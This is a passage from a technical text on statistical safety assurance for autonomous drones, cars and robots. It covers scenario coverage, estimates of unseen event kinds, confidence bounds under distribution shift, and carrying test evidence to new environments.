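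De Gelder and colleagues measured how much of the recordings the database represents by calculating the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, no other vehicle was present or none fitted any category. They point out that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100%, as would a crude division into "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". A score of 100% therefore means that every moment has a label, but the label may not capture what mattered in it. Falsely detected cut-ins would also raise the score.

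A similar measure gives the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% for vehicles directly ahead within 10 metres and was lower for wider areas, partly because no scenario category has a main part for a vehicle two lanes away. The measure is useful for finding missing categories, but it can't detect vehicles that are missing from the recording.

### When new data stop bringing new kinds

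A saturation curve plots the number of different kinds of event found against the amount of data. It flattens as new data increasingly repeat kinds already found. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) drew such curves for simulated city traffic in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*. They ran 100 five-minute driving simulations and analysed each from the viewpoint of every vehicle. This gave 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments, which they classified by their features.

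| Features that define the classes | Share of possible classes seen |
|---|---|
| Roads and signs | 100% |
| Weather, light and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Measured coverage depended on which features defined the classes. With only roads and signs, coverage reached 100% after 12,233 segments, about a ninth of the data. With all features, 3,702 classes, about three-quarters of the total, never appeared. The segments were also unevenly distributed. In the classification by roads, signs and other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three-quarters of the segments.

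Some gaps came from the maps rather than from chance. The simulated cars never met a yield sign in heavy traffic, because the only yield sign on the maps stood on a small side road. More hours on those maps would have flattened the curve without filling the gap. A flat curve, even at 100% of the possible classes, shows that more data from the same source would add little that is new, though data from another city might add a lot. The 1,104 hours are also less varied than they might seem, since all the vehicles in a run shared the same map, time of day and weather setting.

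In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data would justify calling a list of scenario categories complete. They first used a neural network to group HighD scenarios into categories. They then added one imaginary category with a chosen probability and simulated random draws until every category, including the imaginary one, had appeared. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95% confidence.

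| Categories | Imaginary category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The figures in the last column are close to the $3/q$ of the failure-free rule, because the imaginary category is the rarest and determines how many draws are needed. In the first column, the rarest real categories matter more. The researchers had about 14,000 scenarios, enough to call a list of 64 categories complete, but not a list of 128. They warn that their figures are approximate, because they ran far fewer simulations than their formula required. They also balanced the data so that lane-keeping, lane changes to the left and lane changes to the right each made up about a third, so the frequencies do not match those on a real motorway.

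The method assumes only one unlisted category of event, but nobody knows how many there are. If 100 unlisted categories each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, a dataset with a 5% chance of missing each one would miss about five of them.

### The chance that the next event is new

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds without anyone having to know how many there are. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

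$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

In an invented case, the drone's logs contain 5,000 events, such as gusts, birds and lost satellite signals, and 40 kinds of event occur only once. The chance that the next event is of a kind not yet in the logs is about $40/5{,}000 = 0.8\%$.

The estimate works because one of the 5,000 logged events, picked at random, can stand in for the next event. It would be new compared with the other 4,999 only if its kind occurs once in the logs, and this is true of 40 of the 5,000 events. A kind with probability $p$ has a chance of $np(1-p)^{n-1}$ of occurring exactly once in $n$ events. Dividing by $n$ gives $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is almost the same as $p(1-p)^n$, the average amount that this kind adds to the unseen probability. Summing over all kinds gives the estimate.

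New events may be harmless. If the drone fails on a tenth of them, they add 0.0008 to its failure probability per event. The 0.8% estimate is uncertain, because another 5,000 events could well have contained 30 or 50 kinds seen only once. If no kind occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but new kinds may still be possible.

The estimate assumes that events are independent and that future events come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the drone logs the same fog bank 60 times in an hour, a rare kind of event looks common, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low if the engineers logged events only in summer and the drone will fly in winter.

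The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a kind. If all flights count as one kind, the estimated chance of something new is zero. If the engineers record wind to the nearest millimetre per second and position to the nearest centimetre, no two flights are of the same kind and the estimate is 100%. Splitting kinds more finely can raise the estimate but never lower it, and the reverse holds for merging them.

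Pal and colleagues show the effect with 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of data in kinds with few examples rose at each step, and with still finer definitions, about 95% of the data was in kinds seen fewer than five times. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results use the observed shares, which give any unseen kind a share of zero, even though the paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing estimate. Neighbouring recordings also overlapped by half, so they were not independent.

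A sensible rule is to put two events in the same kind only if the system's performance in one is good evidence of its performance in the other. Automatic grouping still requires this judgement. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that coverage claims based on clustering hold only if the chosen features are complete. For example, an algorithm won't separate glare from ordinary daylight if the data omit the angle of the sun.

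### Many rare surprises

Testing a system to find and fix surprises may not work. Koopman (2018) shows why with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
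|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met in testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | far more than 1 million, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is new, before any fixes | almost 0 | about 99% |

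If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful fixes reduce the rate of surprises by 1%. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post, concludes that a simple "drive/fail/fix" process might never make a car acceptably safe.

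Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and real roads could lie anywhere between these two cases. Developers can use their own logs to investigate where they lie. If most of the surprises they record are of kinds they have seen before, fixing them one by one will help a great deal.

More recently, Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that surprises are practically endless because ordinary things combine in new ways. A person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole and a road worker holding up a stop sign look alike, but a car should wait for the worker to turn the sign. He adds that retraining may not fix a known problem. These are good reasons to expect a heavy tail, but he doesn't measure one. He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and counts every mistake not caused by faulty equipment as an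 edge case, so we can't tell from a car's mistakes whether its surprises are rare.

A car may be able to handle a surprise safely without recognising it. If it always leaves enough room to stop, it can stop for a sofa or a goose without identifying it. In his 2018 slides, Koopman proposes pairing the complex driving software with a simple checker, built by traditional methods, that triggers a safety response whenever the vehicle leaves a region specified as safe. If this response handles 90% of surprises, the distance between unhandled ones rises from 1 million to 10 million miles, whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. The thousand surprises met in testing are a random sample of those to come, even if they include only 1% of the kinds. Developers can therefore estimate the percentage handled by counting how many of the thousand the response dealt with, provided they didn't tune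 it on them.

The checker still depends on what the car perceives. If the car's software fails to detect a pedestrian, a checker that uses the same data will treat the road as clear. Robotaxi companies also rely on remote human assistants, and Koopman lists what this requires. The car must detect that it needs help, which is hard because machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must understand the scene and have enough time and control to act. The company must also keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, since the car usually can't correct them. A power cut could make many cars request help at once.

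### Known and unknown hazards

The standard ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken, for instance because a camera can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such behaviour the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The examples here apply these areas to the drone.

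| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: light rain, which the drone handles well | Area 2: freezing rain, which often brings it down |
| Unknown | Area 4: a kite nearby, which nobody considered but the drone would avoid | Area 3: a type of cable that disturbs its compass, which nobody has noticed |

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out the process. Developers specify the system and its ODD, analyse the hazards and their causes, test the known hazardous scenarios and then explore to find unknown ones. If the risk is too high, they change the system. Otherwise they evaluate the remaining risk, deploy the system and keep looking for problems in operation. Discovering an unknown hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and successfully fixing the problem moves it to area 1.

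The two rows need different evidence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The Good–Turing estimate can contribute to the evidence on unknown scenarios, but the drone's 0.8% covers both unknown areas, so it doesn't show how much of that share is hazardous.

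The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* describes the goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, and says that fewer of them means lower risk. In Koopman's heavy-tailed world, however, removing a thousand scenarios from area 3 could lower the risk by only 1%. To judge the remaining risk, developers also need to know how often the remaining scenarios occur and how much harm they cause. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk.

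Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the terminology of industry safety standards for emphasising specifically identified hazards and assuming human supervision. ISO 21448 does address unidentified hazards, but following it doesn't make them easy to find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if unknown hazardous scenarios follow a heavy-tailed distribution, it may be impractical for developers to discover enough of them to be highly confident of safety, even when all the evidence about known hazards favours deployment. It therefore treats field monitoring as essential, alongside improvement during development.

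## When operation differs from testing

A failure rate measured in testing holds only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose they flew the inspection drone with icing on 1% of flights, and the next winter icing occurs on 5%. How much of their evidence still applies depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the test distribution and the distribution the system meets in operation. The failure probability is $\sum_k p_k\theta_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of demands in class $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the failure probability within it, so a shift can take three forms:

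- The mix of classes changes. Icing rises from 1% to 5% of flights, but within each class the drone fails as often as before.
- Behaviour within a class changes. Icing stays at 1%, but it is now mostly freezing rain instead of frost, or the drone's camera has slipped out of focus.
- A class appears that nobody tested. The utility starts flying over snow-covered ground, and no test flight did.

Machine-learning researchers instead distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In a covariate shift, as Hodge and colleagues define it, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. A concept shift is a change in the correct answers for the same inputs. Their example of a covariate shift is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. This is the first kind of difference in the list above if testers flew the drone on some nights, because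 only the mix has changed. It is the third kind if they never did, because night is then a new class. An assessor therefore can't tell from the term "covariate shift" alone whether the existing tests are enough.

The distribution can also shift while the system stays within its ODD. Hodge and colleagues point out that a robot that cleans a hospital and one that delivers medicines in the same hospital encounter different distributions.

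### What reweighting can correct

If only the mix of conditions has changed, the assessor can reweight the old results, just as testers do after flying extra missions in ice. But reweighting can make the estimate less precise. In 10,000 random test flights with 1% icing, about 100 encounter ice, and the standard error of the overall failure probability is about 0.0002. Reweighting the results to 5% icing raises the standard error to about 0.0007, more than half of the estimated probability, because most of the expected failures now come from icing, which was tested on only about 100 flights.

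The method also assumes that the failure rate within each class has stayed the same. This would hold if engineers split the classes until the system was about equally likely to fail on any demand within a class, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* concedes that they can hardly do so systematically. If the testers recorded what kind of ice each flight met, they can split icing into frost and freezing rain and reweight those. Otherwise, they can't use the old tests to correct for a winter with more freezing rain. They also can't correct for a blurred camera unless some of the test flights had one. A new class has no test results to reweight, so the assessor needs new tests or a reason to believe that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones.

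Operators can record the mix of inputs during operation and update the assurance claim to match. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring the operational profile and recalculating the risk whenever the profile changes. After $t$ tests of an input class without a failure, the method estimates that class's failure probability as $1/(t+2)$, so six tests without a failure give an estimate of $1/8$. If the risk has risen, engineers can run enough extra tests to bring it back down, run a fixed number to lower it gradually, or combine the two.

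### Bishop and Povyakalo's bound

Reweighting gives an estimate, but a safety case usually needs a confidence bound. The failure-free rule gives one only if the test mix matches the operational mix. Bishop and Povyakalo extended the rule to mixes that differ in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2017). They had in mind nuclear protection systems such as the one at Sizewell B, which engineers tested with 5,000 simulated demands.

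Suppose a system passes all $n_k$ tests in each class $k$. If its failure probability in class $k$ is $\theta_k$, the chance of passing every test is $\prod_k(1-\theta_k)^{n_k}$. At confidence $1-\alpha$, the assessor rules out every combination of failure probabilities for which this chance is below $\alpha$. The upper bound on the failure probability in operation is the largest value of $\sum_k p_k\theta_k$ among the remaining combinations, where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in operation.

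Bishop and Povyakalo found no simple exact formula for this maximum, so they replaced $(1-\theta_k)^{n_k}$ with $e^{-n_k\theta_k}$, which is never smaller. The replacement can only add combinations, so the resulting bound errs on the safe side. After taking logarithms, the condition for a combination to remain is

$$\sum_k n_k\theta_k \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

This works like a budget. At 95% confidence the budget is $\ln 20$, or about 3. Raising $\theta_k$ uses up the budget at a rate of $n_k$ and raises the overall failure probability at a rate of $p_k$. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the largest $p_k/n_k$, which is the class with the fewest tests for its share of use. With $t_k = n_k/N$ as the share of tests in class $k$, the bound is

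$$\max_k\left(\frac{p_k}{n_k}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \;=\; \max_k\left(\frac{p_k}{t_k}\right)\times\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

The last factor is the ordinary bound for failure-free testing. A mismatch between the mix of conditions in operation and the mix in testing multiplies this bound by the largest ratio of any condition's operational share to its test share.

A failure probability can't exceed 1, so a class can use the whole budget only if it has at least three tests for 95% confidence, or five for 99%. With fewer tests, the formula is still safe but more conservative than necessary. In that case, the exact procedure sets the class's failure probability to 1 and assigns the rest of the budget to the next-worst class.

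In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes. Ten percentage points of use then move from class 5 to class 3.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of use after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

The 95% bound is about 0.001 before the shift. Afterwards the formula gives 0.051, which is 51 times as much, and a numerical calculation without the approximation gives 0.040. This is because six tests without a failure can't rule out a failure probability of 39% in class 3, which makes up 10.2% of the new mix, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. Discarding tests until the rest match the new mix also shows the loss, because only about 59 of the original 3,000 remain, including all six from class 3.

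If the share of a class might be higher than expected by $\Delta p$, running $N\Delta p$ extra tests in that class in advance keeps the bound unchanged. For an increase of ten percentage points, that means 300 extra tests. The table shows the worst bound if ten percentage points of use move to any one class, not necessarily class 3.

| Test campaign | Total tests | Worst 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
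| As above | 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 300 more in class 3 | 3,300 | about 0.0022 |
| 300 more in every class | 4,500 | 0.001 |

In the second row, the weak point shifts from class 3 to class 1, which has only 234 tests. The formula gives a value closer to 0.0023, which fits the factor of 2.3 that Bishop and Povyakalo mention, so the printed figure is probably an error. They expect the extra testing to be modest in practice. With 50 rare classes, a minimum of five tests in each adds at most 250 to a campaign of 4,600. But five tests in 4,600 preserve the bound only if a class makes up less than about 0.11% of use.

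For the drone, 4,603 failure-free flights in the original mix would include about 46 in ice. To cover a rise to 5% icing, the testers would need another 184 icing flights. The drone has a 39% chance of completing 46 icing flights without a failure, but a 1% chance of completing 230. The extra flights would almost certainly produce a failure, which is the right result because the drone fails more than once in 1,000 flights at 5% icing.

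If the assessor knows only that no class will exceed some share $p_{\max}$, every class needs $(p_{\max}/q)\ln(1/\alpha)$ failure-free tests to support a bound of $q$. With no limit on the shares, $p_{\max}$ is 1, and each class needs the full $(1/q)\ln(1/\alpha)$ failure-free tests.

An older formula by Ehrenberger, $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_k p_k^2/n_k$, looks similar but isn't safe. Bishop and Povyakalo report that it gives 0.0021 in their example. That figure seems to omit the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and including it gives about 0.006. Both values are far below the true bound of 0.040.

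### Ratios and differences

The ratio rule also holds for the failure probabilities themselves, whether or not any test failed. Let $P$ be the failure probability in the test mix and $P'$ the one in operation. Then

$$P' = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{t_k}\,t_k\theta_k \;\le\; \max_k\left(\frac{p_k}{t_k}\right) P$$

One could instead measure the difference between the two mixes by their total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|p_k-t_k|$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. This is the fraction of demands that have moved from one class to another. In the worst case, every demand that moved used to succeed and now fails, so $P'$ is at most $P$ plus the distance.

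When icing rises from 1% to 5% of the drone's flights and clear days fall from 70% to 66%, the distance is 0.04 and the largest ratio is 5.

| | Failure probability at 5% icing |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.00126 |
| Ratio bound, 5 × 0.00046 | 0.0023 |
| Additive bound, 0.00046 + 0.04 | 0.040 |

The ratio bound is less than twice the true value, while the additive bound is 32 times it. Making the drone ten times more reliable in every class would cut the ratio bound by a factor of ten but leave the additive bound at 0.040. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 flights with the additive bound, the two mixes would have to differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody can predict next winter's weather that accurately. Additive bounds are therefore nearly useless for rare failures, at least when the assessor knows nothing about the individual classes.

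The bounds improve a lot if the assessor knows that no class fails on more than 2% of flights or fewer than 0.01%. Each flight that moves can then add at most 0.0199 to the total, so the additive bound is $0.00046 + 0.04\times0.0199$, or 0.00126. This equals the true value because the flights moved from the safest class to the most dangerous one.

The ratio also has a weakness with very rare classes. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that if engineers estimate that a scenario makes up one demand in a million, but it could be as common as one in 10,000, the bound might increase a hundredfold. This applies only to enormous test campaigns. A campaign of 4,600 tests would almost certainly include none from that class, and even if the system failed on every such demand, the class would add only 0.0001 to a bound of 0.001.

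For a class with no tests at all, the ratio divides by zero and has no limit. The tests are compatible with any failure probability in that class, including 1. Here the additive approach is the right one. If untested classes make up a share $u$ of operation, then

$$P' \le \max_{k\ \text{tested}}\left(\frac{p_k}{t_k}\right)P + u$$

A claim of one failure in 1,000 flights therefore requires untested conditions to make up less than 0.1% of flights, however well the drone performs in tested conditions. Engineers can estimate this share, $u$, from logs with the Good–Turing method, as long as operation resembles those logs.

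### The worst case within a set

These bounds require knowing the new mix, or at least limits on it. Distributionally robust evaluation finds the highest failure probability over a set of distributions, usually all those within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the test distribution. If total variation measures the distance, the worst mix for the drone always moves flights from clear days to icing.

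| Radius | Icing in the worst mix | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.00066 |
| 0.04 | 5% | 0.00126 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.00245 |

Control engineers apply the same idea to disturbances such as gusts. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) treats the problem as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system in a safe region while an opponent picks the distribution of disturbances from a set. The system is safe at the 99% level, for example, if the controller can keep the probability of staying in that region above 99% for every distribution in the set.

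Total variation treats a gust of 12.1 metres per second and a gust of 40 as equally different from one of 12. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart conditions are. It is the smallest average change in conditions needed to turn one distribution into the other, so if every flight meets 1 metre per second more wind than in testing, the distance is 1. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses this distance to certify safety for a set of distributions with simulations drawn from only one. It does so with a stricter definition of failure that includes some near misses. If a drone rarely comes close to failing in the simulated wind, slightly different wind won't often make it fail.

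An assurance argument can cover untested conditions that are close to tested ones, but it must assume that the system responds smoothly to small changes in conditions. This assumption is plausible for a rotor in stronger wind, but much less so for a neural network that processes camera images.

The hardest part is justifying the radius. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Mitigation of Risk of Cascading Failures* (2023) sets it from the number of samples and a confidence level, so that the set has a stated chance of containing the true distribution. The set can then shrink as data accumulate, which makes sense for sampling error but not for a distribution shift. Ten thousand more summer flights would shrink the set around the summer distribution, but the winter distribution would be just as far from the summer one. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*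 (2019), a finance paper, warns that if the distribution at the centre is wrong, the confidence level attached to the radius may be meaningless.

An assessor can report the radius at which the claim fails instead of choosing one. For the drone and a limit of one failure in 1,000 flights, that radius is 0.027, which corresponds to icing on 3.7% of flights. The utility can compare this percentage with weather records and its own plans without using any statistical theory. If icing reached 6% in two of the last twenty winters, the claim isn't good enough. This method works only for shifts between classes whose failure probabilities the testers have measured.

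### How much performance falls in practice

Researchers have to measure how much worse a system gets when conditions change within a class or a new class appears, because no formula predicts it. Several did so in 2025 and 2026.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard benchmark for driving software lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test areas hardly overlapped, trained each model once on the old split and once on the new, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the version trained on the old split had often trained on other drives through the same places. The maximum score is 100, and a scene scores zero if the plan fails completely.

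| Model | Score, old division | Score, new division | Scenes scoring zero, old | Scenes scoring zero, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The average scores fell by a few points, but complete failures nearly doubled for two of the models. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where the first version had trained on a drive through the same place in the same direction, and only 0.7 points elsewhere. This is good evidence that the models had memorised places. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own test set, as a benchmark normally would, Latent TransFuser lost 0.3 points instead of 3.8, because the two test sets contained different mixes of scenes. They also mention that Löwens and colleagues had earlier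 removed one city from the training data and found no loss for DrivoR on partly re-rendered scenes, so the size of the effect may depend on the test method.

An ODD that lists road types and weather would not reveal this shift, because familiar and unfamiliar streets both fall within the same class, such as "city street, dry, daytime".

A driving model can collide more often in a country where it was not trained. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for a model trained only on data from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.51%, 0.45% and 0.10% in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The average error in its planned path only about doubled. Letting the model adapt as it drove lowered the three Singapore collision rates to 0.47%, 0.25% and 0.06%, still well above the Boston rate.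 The exact ratios between the Singapore and Boston rates are not very reliable, because a rate as low as 0.01% probably rests on very few collisions.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on another dataset. Compared with clear daytime scenes, the detectors' average precision fell by 0–3% in fog, 16–24% in snow, 19–35% in rain and 50–63% at night. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in conditions, but the clear daytime images come from a different collection than the fog, snow, rain and night images, and the collections may also differ in cameras, places and labelling.

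The night figures also depend on weighting. The study averages cars, buses, trucks and people equally, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. By that average, one of the detectors, YOLO11m, loses 54%, but the loss is about 26% if each kind of object is weighted by its number in the night images. Both figures are correct. The second is closer to what a car would meet on those roads, while the first better reflects the detector's poor results with trucks at night, when it found only five of the 22.

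Robot arms are also sensitive to changes in what their cameras show. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, ran one control model 1,040 times across four simulated kitchen tasks. They repeated each run with the same starting state and random seed, changing only one thing. With clear images, the robot succeeded in 73.8% of runs. More blur reduced this to 55%, 22.5% and finally zero. Dimming the lights made little difference. Turning the camera by up to 2 degrees did not change the success rate, and only comparing the paired runs showed that four successes had become failures and four failures had become successes.

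Bigger changes did not always do more harm. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, while turning it by up to 10 degrees lowered it by 14. With 80 runs per condition, that difference may well be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also kept only the four of 16 candidate tasks that the robot could already do fairly well, and left out two other models that did too poorly. The success rate with clear images matches the screening results exactly, so they may have used the same runs to choose the tasks and to set the baseline, which would slightly exaggerate the losses.

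*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot-control models on eight simulated tasks. In normal conditions, they succeeded in 64–98% of runs. Changes made before a run, such as moving an object or the camera, lowered each model's success rate by an average of 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes made during a run lowered it by 17 to 32 points. The models' ranking also changed. FastWAM did better than π0.5 in normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but worse when things changed during the run (70.1% against 73.8%). Some models kept reaching for an object's usual location after it had been moved.

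These averages show that a high score in familiar conditions is weak evidence of good performance in unfamiliar ones. They are not failure rates for any real use, because they combine changes chosen for variety, and nobody knows how often a household robot's camera gets knocked out of place. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that developers limit claims of robustness to the changes they have tested.

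Training on more varied data helps when conditions change. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared robots trained on a single task with robots first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks and then tuned to that task. The team tested both kinds in simulation and on real robots, running the real trials blind and in random order, with 50 runs for each task, model and condition. Changed conditions lowered success on most tasks for both kinds of robot. On 16 simulated tasks, the broadly trained robots were clearly better on three in normal conditions and on ten in changed ones, so a comparison only in normal conditions would have missed most of the difference.

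Fifty runs are enough to detect a large drop in success but provide almost no information about rare failures. Even if all fifty succeed, the failure-free rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

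## Carrying evidence to a new environment

Suppose a utility's fleet of inspection drones has flown 3,000 missions on the coast without a failure, and another utility wants to fly the same model inland, where the weather is milder. If assessors knew what share of flights fell into each class at both sites, they could reweight the coastal record or correct its confidence bound. Often, though, they know only that the new environment, B, seems no harder than the old one, A.

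### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. Engineers sometimes want to include a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed under the standard. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) explains that the standard allows this only if the instrument is "proven in use".

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give a strict summary of the conditions, in which the record must come from an identical system in identical conditions. Omron, which makes industrial controllers, gives a milder wording from part 2 of the standard, in which the earlier conditions must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones and engineers must cover any difference with analysis and testing. The milder wording doesn't define "sufficiently close", and under either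 wording the record is accepted or rejected as a whole.

Salako and colleagues think the strict rule discards useful evidence. They accept that after any change, the old record is no longer a sample of what the assessor wants to predict. But small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the record is still relevant, though somewhat less than before. Discarding it matters most when the target failure rate is extremely low, because assessors then never have enough evidence.

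### Putting a number on "no worse"

Their method gives the old record partial credit. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the unknown failure probabilities in the two environments. The assessor states a probability $\phi$ that $X_B \le X_A$, and a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$ in each environment. The assessor also names a floor $p_l$, the lowest failure probability considered possible. Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with such beliefs, then gives the confidence $c$ that $X_B$ is below a required bound $p$. After $n_A$ and $n_B$ demands without a failure, and if $\phi$ is greater than $\theta$,

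$$c = \frac{(\phi+\theta-1)\,G}{(\phi+\theta-1)\,G + (1-\phi)\,H + (\phi-\theta)\,J}$$

where $G=(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}$, $H=(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}$ and $J=(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}$.

In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in city A and wants to deploy it in city B. The bound is one death in 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, and the goal is a hundred times stricter. The company is 90% confident of meeting the goal in each city and 95% confident that B is no worse than A. The least favourable prior then consists of four possibilities.

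| Possibility | Deaths per mile in A | Deaths per mile in B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both cities | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 85% |
| Unsafe in both | just above $10^{-8}$ | just above $10^{-8}$ | 5% |
| Safe only in A | $10^{-15}$ | just above $10^{-8}$ | 5% |
| Safe only in B | 1 | $10^{-10}$ | 5% |

The next table, calculated from their formulas, shows how many miles the car must then drive in B without a death to reach 95% confidence. The last column is for a company that is only 80% confident that B is no worse.

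| Miles without a death in A | Miles needed in B, $\phi = 0.95$ | Miles needed in B, $\phi = 0.80$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 million | 75 million |
| 1 million | 81 million | 87 million |
| 75 million | 51 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |

With $\phi = 0.80$, the record from A never helps. The company allows a 20% chance that B is worse than A, and only a 10% chance that the car misses its goal in B. Under the least favourable prior, the car can therefore be nearly perfect in A whenever it is unsafe in B, so clean miles in A do nothing to rule out an unsafe car in B. With $\phi = 0.95$, the chance that B is worse is only 5%, so only half of the 10% fits this pattern, and clean miles in A can rule out the other half.

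Even then, a short clean record in A slightly weakens the case for safety in B. The first clean mile rules out a car that always fails in A, which the table listed as safe in B. The company needs about 12 million clean miles in A to make up for this. The benefit is greatest at about 460 million miles and then declines. A car that merely met its goal would probably have killed someone within 10 billion miles, so a clean record that long suggests that the car is nearly perfect in A. Under this prior, such a car is unsafe in B.

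Nothing the company stated rules out that excellent performance in one city implies poor performance in another, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes this. When the worst case is absurd, they recommend checking whether the assessor has left out a belief that the evidence supports. They also warn against picking whichever form of belief gives the best result.

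### Stress tests and gentler environments

Stress testing is one way to support the claim that B is no worse. Testers make A harsher than B by giving difficult classes of demand a larger share, while keeping the mix of demands within each class the same. Let $q_k$ be the failure probability in class $k$, $t_k$ its share of tests and $p_k$ its share in use. Then

$$X_B = \sum_k p_k q_k \;\le\; \sum_k t_k q_k = X_A$$

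If the testers raise icing from 1% to 15% of the drone's flights and add night and rain flights to reach 25% and 20%, leaving 40% for clear days, the drone's failure probability rises from 0.00046 to about 0.0034. The testers can use the argument without knowing these figures, as long as they know which classes are harder.

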